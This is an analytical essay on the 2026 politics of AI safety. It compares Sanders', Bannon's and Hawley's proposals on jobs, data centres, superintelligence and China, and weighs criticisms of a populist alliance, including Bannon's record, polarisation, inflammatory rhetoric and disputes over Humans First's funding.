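Neither bill would give money to people who lose their jobs. Sanders has separate plans for that, including a June 2026 proposal to pay Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. This would establish that the public owns part of the gains, but it would replace very little of a lost salary. Bannon's remedies focus more on the industry than on the workers. He wants to break up the big firms, stop the data centres and cut off China.

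| | Bannon | Hawley | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Follows Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs | Warns of 10–20% unemployment; wants companies to report AI layoffs | Nearly 100 million jobs in a decade, by his staff's estimate; wants the public to share the gains |
| Data centres | Backs the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | Wants them to supply their own power, so that households don't pay | Moratorium until Congress passes protections |
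| Superintelligence | Signed a call for a ban until it is safe and the public agrees | Federal testing of advanced systems | Permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI |
| China | Cut it off from American chips and technology | Proposed in 2025 to ban trade and joint research in AI | Treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Who should act | The president | Congress | Congress, with the president negotiating the treaty |

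### A treaty with China or a quarantine

At the Assembly, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi at their summit the following week. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home. Curi quotes his demands: "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

Any programme to slow AI down needs an answer to Speaker Johnson's objection that America would lose the race. Sanders says China would agree to stop too under a treaty, while Bannon says a quarantine would keep China from catching up. But a treaty needs a way to check that China is complying, and a quarantine would give China every reason to develop its own chips and ignore American worries about safety.

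The two policies are also hard to combine. If Washington had already cut off all chips and technology, it would have less to offer Beijing in a negotiation. If it offered to restore some of them in return for a pause, Bannon would presumably call that surrender. But the policies are not strictly incompatible, since the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while restricting exports of advanced technology to it.

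Sanders' bills are also tougher on chip exports than his speech suggests. The data centre bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those he wants America to pass. That would exclude China and most American allies. His superintelligence bill lists export controls as one way to enforce a worldwide ban. A joint programme could therefore begin with chip restrictions, but Sanders and Bannon would probably disagree about when to end them. Sanders would lift them for a country that adopted similar rules. Bannon objects to the Communist Party itself, so better Chinese AI laws would probably not satisfy him.

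The Trump-Xi summit on 25 September gave neither Bannon nor Sanders what he wanted. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a formal dialogue was to meet by November. There was no binding agreement, and *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as seeing "no specific new AI developments". An incident channel may be useful in a crisis, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country. The outcome is still somewhat closer to what Sanders asked for, since Bannon wants less contact with China over AI.

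### Congress or the president

Bannon argues on practical grounds against waiting for Congress. He said at the Assembly that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and concluded, "This is going to have to be executive action." He is right that legislation is slow. Gioino reports that Sanders' superintelligence bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

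An executive order can do much less than a law. A president can restrict exports, set conditions for government contracts and use emergency powers that Congress has already granted. He can't create new crimes or a cabinet department by himself, so he couldn't enact the core of the Sanders–Casar bill by order. Orders are also easy to undo. In 2023 President Biden used one to make AI developers report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

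This affects what a coalition would ask for. Sanders' allies would try to win committees and votes in Congress, while Bannon's would try to persuade Trump and his advisers. Sanders also has reason to distrust Bannon's route, because it would give more discretion to a president whose "ignorance" about AI he called "truly embarrassing" in the same speech. Bannon acknowledged on stage that the two have "a quite different opinion" of Trump. Hawley, who writes bills, sides with Sanders on working through Congress, though he shares Bannon's view of China.

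In practice, both a law and Sanders' treaty would depend on Trump. He would have to sign any bill Congress passed, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override his veto, and only he could negotiate the treaty.

On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". Only the president can formally declare one, as Gioino points out, so the speech had no legal effect, and Sanders was asking Congress to act. According to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, he went well beyond jobs, citing warnings from Hinton and Bengio that AI could cause human extinction. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (quoted by Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

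### Has Trump moved?

Trump has not moved closer to Bannon's position. On 14 September, the day before the Assembly, he wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Eight days later he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). After the summit with Xi, he said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is".

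On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He uses the new term for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. This is awkward for Sanders and Bannon, who want to prohibit superintelligence, because the government now officially promotes AI under the same name.

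The midterm elections in November didn't change Trump's mind either. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, and voters passed 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centres, according to Giella. Three days after the election, Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026).

Bannon's best hope may be Trump's advisers. In September The Atlantic described a divided cabinet: Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to keep out (Raw Story summarises the report). Trump's statements since then give no sign that Wiles or Bessent has persuaded him.

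Sanders gained more from the elections. He called the data centre votes "an unmistakable message", though a vote against a data centre may have more to do with electricity bills than with superintelligence. From January, Democrats will decide which bills get a vote, and Sanders is due to chair the Senate's labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs. He plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill, but a majority won't be enough to pass it, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could still veto it. Sanders would need the support of many Republicans. Hawley is perhaps the most obvious candidate, but his own bills require testing and disclosure rather than a ban.

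## Why are some safety advocates and critics uneasy about an alliance with Bannon?

Few AI safety advocates have publicly criticised Bannon by name. PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign against the race to superintelligence, both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as did Bannon. Advocates who have doubts mostly object to populist allies of any kind, left or right. The fiercest attacks come from outside the safety movement, from socialists who regard Bannon as a fascist and from conservatives who think safety advocates are using him.

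### Bannon's record

Someone who thinks Bannon is a danger to democracy may reasonably not want to help present him as a defender of humanity. He used *War Room* to promote Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election and the effort to overturn the result. "All hell is going to break loose tomorrow," he told listeners on 5 January 2021, the day before Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Prosecutors never charged him over the attack, but he served four months in prison in 2024 for contempt of Congress after refusing to testify to the House committee investigating it.

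Joseph Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders who spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly of "politically legitimizing the fascist right" in *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published on the World Socialist Web Site the day after the event. He complained that Tegmark, as master of ceremonies, had introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical terms. He also objected to the presence of Amy Kremer, whose organisation Women for America First held the rally in Washington that preceded the attack on the Capitol.

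Kishore's site is Trotskyist and regards Sanders and the unions as obstacles to a real workers' movement, so he would probably have condemned the event even without Bannon. But Sanders gave a similar warning in 2018, when Bannon was trying to unite Europe's nationalist parties in a group called The Movement and Sanders wanted a new international left to fight it. According to Truthout's *Bernie Sanders Calls for a New International Left*, Bannon thought he could lure progressives to the nationalist right, and Sanders condemned the attempt. AI gives Bannon a better opportunity to do this than he had in 2018, because he and the left now share a grievance.

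Neither Sanders nor FLI seems to have answered Kishore. Sanders has said only that many people on the right share his concerns about AI. The Assembly's organisers wrote in their programme, quoted by NPR, that "centering our common humanity" would maintain trust and help people solve problems together. That is a reason to invite conservatives, but it doesn't explain why Bannon should be one of them.

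A better reply is that a rule strict enough to exclude Bannon would exclude many other Republicans. Hawley, one of the few Republicans writing serious AI bills, led the Senate objections to certifying the 2020 result. The rule would still leave some allies, such as Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who also spoke at the Assembly and who voted to accept Biden's victory.

How much weight to give Bannon's record depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Refusing useful help because of the helper's other politics looks self-indulgent if superintelligence has a substantial chance of killing everyone, but if the chance is tiny, making Bannon more respectable could easily do more harm than his help does good. One critic of MAGA allies conceded in a 2025 online debate among safety advocates that such an alliance would be distasteful to anyone who didn't think disaster fairly likely.

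### Polarisation

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and he fears that a badly run movement could ruin both, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. His objection applies as much to a campaign led by Sanders as to one led by Bannon. Voters with weak opinions tend to take their cues from politicians they already like or dislike. If they come to see AI safety as one camp's project, people in the other may oppose it without considering the arguments.

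The safety movement was not politically neutral before the populists arrived. In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does safety research, surveyed alignment researchers (who work on making AI do what people intend) and effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much of the research on AI safety. Fewer than 2% of respondents called themselves conservative, according to *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an essay the company published late that year. The rest included centrists and libertarians as well as people on the left, but Republicans could reasonably think that the movement wasn't theirs. The essay also cited a recent letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures, which five Democrats and no Republicans had signed.

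This is why many advocates welcome allies on the right. A reader replying to Transformer wrote that "a purely lefty movement is not going to move a right wing administration". As a precedent, the reader cited Utah Senator Mike Lee's failed attempt to sell off federal land in 2025, and thought mass opposition from Trump's supporters had been crucial in stopping it. Allies on the right will still matter after the midterms, because Democrats will need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate.

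Bannon probably makes the issue less partisan, at least for now. As long as he and Sanders are attacking the same companies, neither party's voters can easily dismiss the cause as the other side's. The greater danger may be a split between populists and everyone else. A cause whose most famous speakers are Sanders and Bannon could put off both pro-business Republicans and pro-growth Democrats.

Safety advocates can also reach Republicans without Bannon. AE Studio's staff had been meeting Republican policymakers and congressional aides, arguing that safety research would help America beat China and need not slow progress. They found their listeners receptive, especially to evidence of poor security at the leading laboratories. They also concluded that the work needed real conservatives, not "people who are kinda pretending to be". Their approach contradicts much of what Bannon wants, and it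 hasn't persuaded Trump. The essay described Trump as probably sympathetic to the basic concern, but by September 2026 he was calling it a hoax.

Another objection is that MAGA allies are unreliable. In the 2025 debate, the same critic argued that Trump's supporters were more loyal to him than to any principle, so many would abandon the cause if he embraced AI. Trump has since embraced it wholeheartedly, but Bannon has not changed his position. *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) reports that Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee for Georgia, organised a bus tour against data centres through important midterm states. In late September, a slim majority of Republican voters still thought AI was developing too fast. So far, the evidence goes against the prediction, although Trump has not yet made Bannon choose between him and the cause.

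### "Holy war"

Leicht also worries that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints about AI will end up dropping the danger of extinction, which he believes should be its central concern. Alex McCoy, who was then head of left coalition at Humans First, the campaign group that Kremer chairs, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres were the "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires and executives trying to concentrate power. He is surely right that these subjects bring more people to a protest. But breaking up the companies could solve the problem McCoy describes and still leave several smaller firms building machines that nobody can control.

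Geoffrey Miller's speech at NatCon in September 2025 shows how much the message can change. Miller, a conservative and a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has long been part of the AI safety community. Nguyen reported in The Verge that Miller called for "a literal holy war" against AI developers at the conference, where Bannon gave closing remarks.

Those words are Nguyen's and do not appear in the speech text Miller published. Miller asked for strict regulation, treaties and a worldwide campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build superintelligence. But he also wanted people to treat its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". That language makes "holy war" a fair description of the tone, though "literal" wrongly suggests that he was calling for violence.

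Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He covered extinction fairly quickly, because he had found that audiences think it too speculative or distant, and spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived. He also compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs, refuse to assimilate and multiply faster than the native population. The comparison adds nothing to the case that AI is dangerous, and it would offend many of the people whose support is needed for a ban.

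Miller also overstated some of the evidence. He said that the more people know about AI, the likelier they think it is to doom humanity. When a reader challenged this online, he narrowed it to people who know about AI *risk*. That is a much weaker claim, since people who are already worried are more likely to study the risks. But he kept much of the usual safety argument. He explained that developers don't understand how their systems work, and he described the contest with China as a race towards a cliff, in which both countries would be better off stopping. He recommended treaties to a nationalist audience, a policy closer to Sanders' than to Bannon's.

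In the online debate that followed The Verge's report, the critic who doubted MAGA's loyalty also thought that many of the movement's complaints were really about AI having the wrong politics. If so, a company could satisfy them by releasing a conservative chatbot, which would do nothing for safety. This may be true of some activists, but Bannon's objections to unaccountable power and lost jobs would apply to a conservative chatbot too. Another participant pointed out that Miller was a poor guide to what MAGA thinks, because he was already a safety advocate. For the same reason, one can't blame populist allies for his language, which he chose himself to win them over.

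Miller replied that people were judging a speech they had not read, and he then posted it in full. He argued that conservative influencers were the best counterweight to the AI enthusiasts advising Trump, and that anyone who cared more about safety than partisan politics should get to know them. He said he had tried to address his audience on their own terms, and he reported good questions, interest from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen for *War Room*. This is a good defence of speaking to conservatives but a much weaker one of calling researchers traitors, since AE Studio had found Republicans willing to listen without that accusation.

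The fear that such language could lead to violence has some basis. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had written about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI condemned the attack. If the reports are accurate, the suspect was drawing on the safety movement's own warnings rather than anything Bannon or Miller had said, and a warning that a company may kill everyone is inflammatory even when worded politely.

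Safety organisations can discipline their own staff, but nobody can expel Bannon from the coalition, because it has no membership. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks. Clips had surfaced of a podcast on which he said people should respond to the AI race by marching to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording.

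The article in Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better option than attacking executives, and that climate campaigners built a mass movement with little violence against the heads of oil companies. This is plausible, but some AI campaigners think everyone could die within a few years, and that belief may tempt a desperate person to violence more than the prospect of a slower disaster would.

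### Humans First and the charge of hidden money

Some conservatives have nearly the opposite suspicion to Kishore's and think safety advocates are exploiting the populist right. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to win over conservatives.

The part about the group's origins has some support. The Dossier reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First in California. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, describes a Fox News review of the incorporation records that found Center staff listed as the group's first employees, and an NBC News report that the Center had lent it start-up money. The Dossier adds that the Center has received more than $12 million from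 Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But that money went to the Center, and neither article gives the size of the loan or establishes who funds Humans First now.

Calling the group a front is a bigger claim, because it implies that its public faces are insincere or controlled by someone else. Allen, whom The Dossier describes as a co-founder and now a senior fellow, was attacking transhumanism on *War Room* before Humans First existed. Kremer holds a Republican Party office and is risking her standing with Trump. The Dossier accepts that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine. "The coalition's architects didn't build these views. They harvested them," it concludes. It also hints that Bannon's promotion of the group on social media is part of a secret influence operation, but offers no evidence that anyone paid him. It assumes that "safety"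 is a code word, but doesn't otherwise show that the group wants to censor anything.

Curtis' evidence of a left-wing network is weaker. A branch of the Illinois Green Party organised a Humans First protest near Chicago, and demonstrators at another in California carried signs against immigration enforcement. This shows who responded to the group's call for protests, but not who runs it. Kishore, by contrast, treats Humans First as the organisation of Kremer, whom he counts among the far right. Neither description fits the group's whole history. Curtis quotes Fox News' own report that it began as a bipartisan project, and Alex McCoy worked there openly to recruit the left.

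Humans First does not appear to have directly answered the charge about its funding. Its website now calls it a "conservative social movement" that wants to put the future of AI "in the hands of everyday people", though it used to call itself nonpartisan. The Dossier complains that the site does not name its founders. This is the fairest part of the criticism, because someone joining a conservative movement would probably want to know that a San Francisco safety organisation helped to start it. Humans First could settle much of the argument by naming its founders and donors.

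Its opponents also have backers. Curtis uses Innovation Council footage of sparse protests, and the Council is a group that aims to advance Trump's AI policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have attacked safety advocates as "doomers". One network of such funds, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million. FLI also pays for persuasion, through 30 projects that make online content about AI safety. It plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, a small sum by comparison.

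The Trump administration has also made effective altruism a villain, blaming it for spreading "doom" about AI. Critics told Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that these attacks distract from the public's growing concern. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite complaint to The Dossier's. He thinks the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wants humanists to lead instead. The AI safety movement did provide early investment for Anthropic, so a populist who wants to stop the industry might have more reason to worry about the donors' ties to Silicon Valley than about their supposed plans for censorship.

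### Unions and local campaigns

Some organisers on the left would rather build a movement that doesn't depend on celebrities from either side. Austin McCoy looks to labour struggles and grassroots coalitions in his 2026 Truthout essay, *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*. He wants workers and communities to take control of how companies develop technology and direct it towards useful ends, away from weapons, policing and surveillance. Bannon could accept McCoy's attack on oligarchs, but probably not the rest of his programme.

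Critics who prefer local campaigns can still work with conservatives. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, was encouraged by victories over data centres in both Democratic and Republican areas. On 18 July Humans First called a national day of protest aimed at 120 construction projects in 37 states. Virginia Heffernan attended a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, for The New Republic. Her article, *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, describes dozens of people chanting "We want water, not AI!" in heavy rain. Another writer there thought most of the protesters were on the left. Heffernan welcomed the alliance and was reminded of both the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, the left-wing protests against the banks in 2011.

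The people in Kenilworth could join a protest called by one of Trump's activists without praising her or sharing her views on the 2020 election. This is easy in a local campaign because the campaigners usually want one decision from one council. But a council can only refuse a building, and a company can often find another site. Advocates who want to stop superintelligence need a national law or a treaty, so they have to decide which Republicans they are willing to work with.
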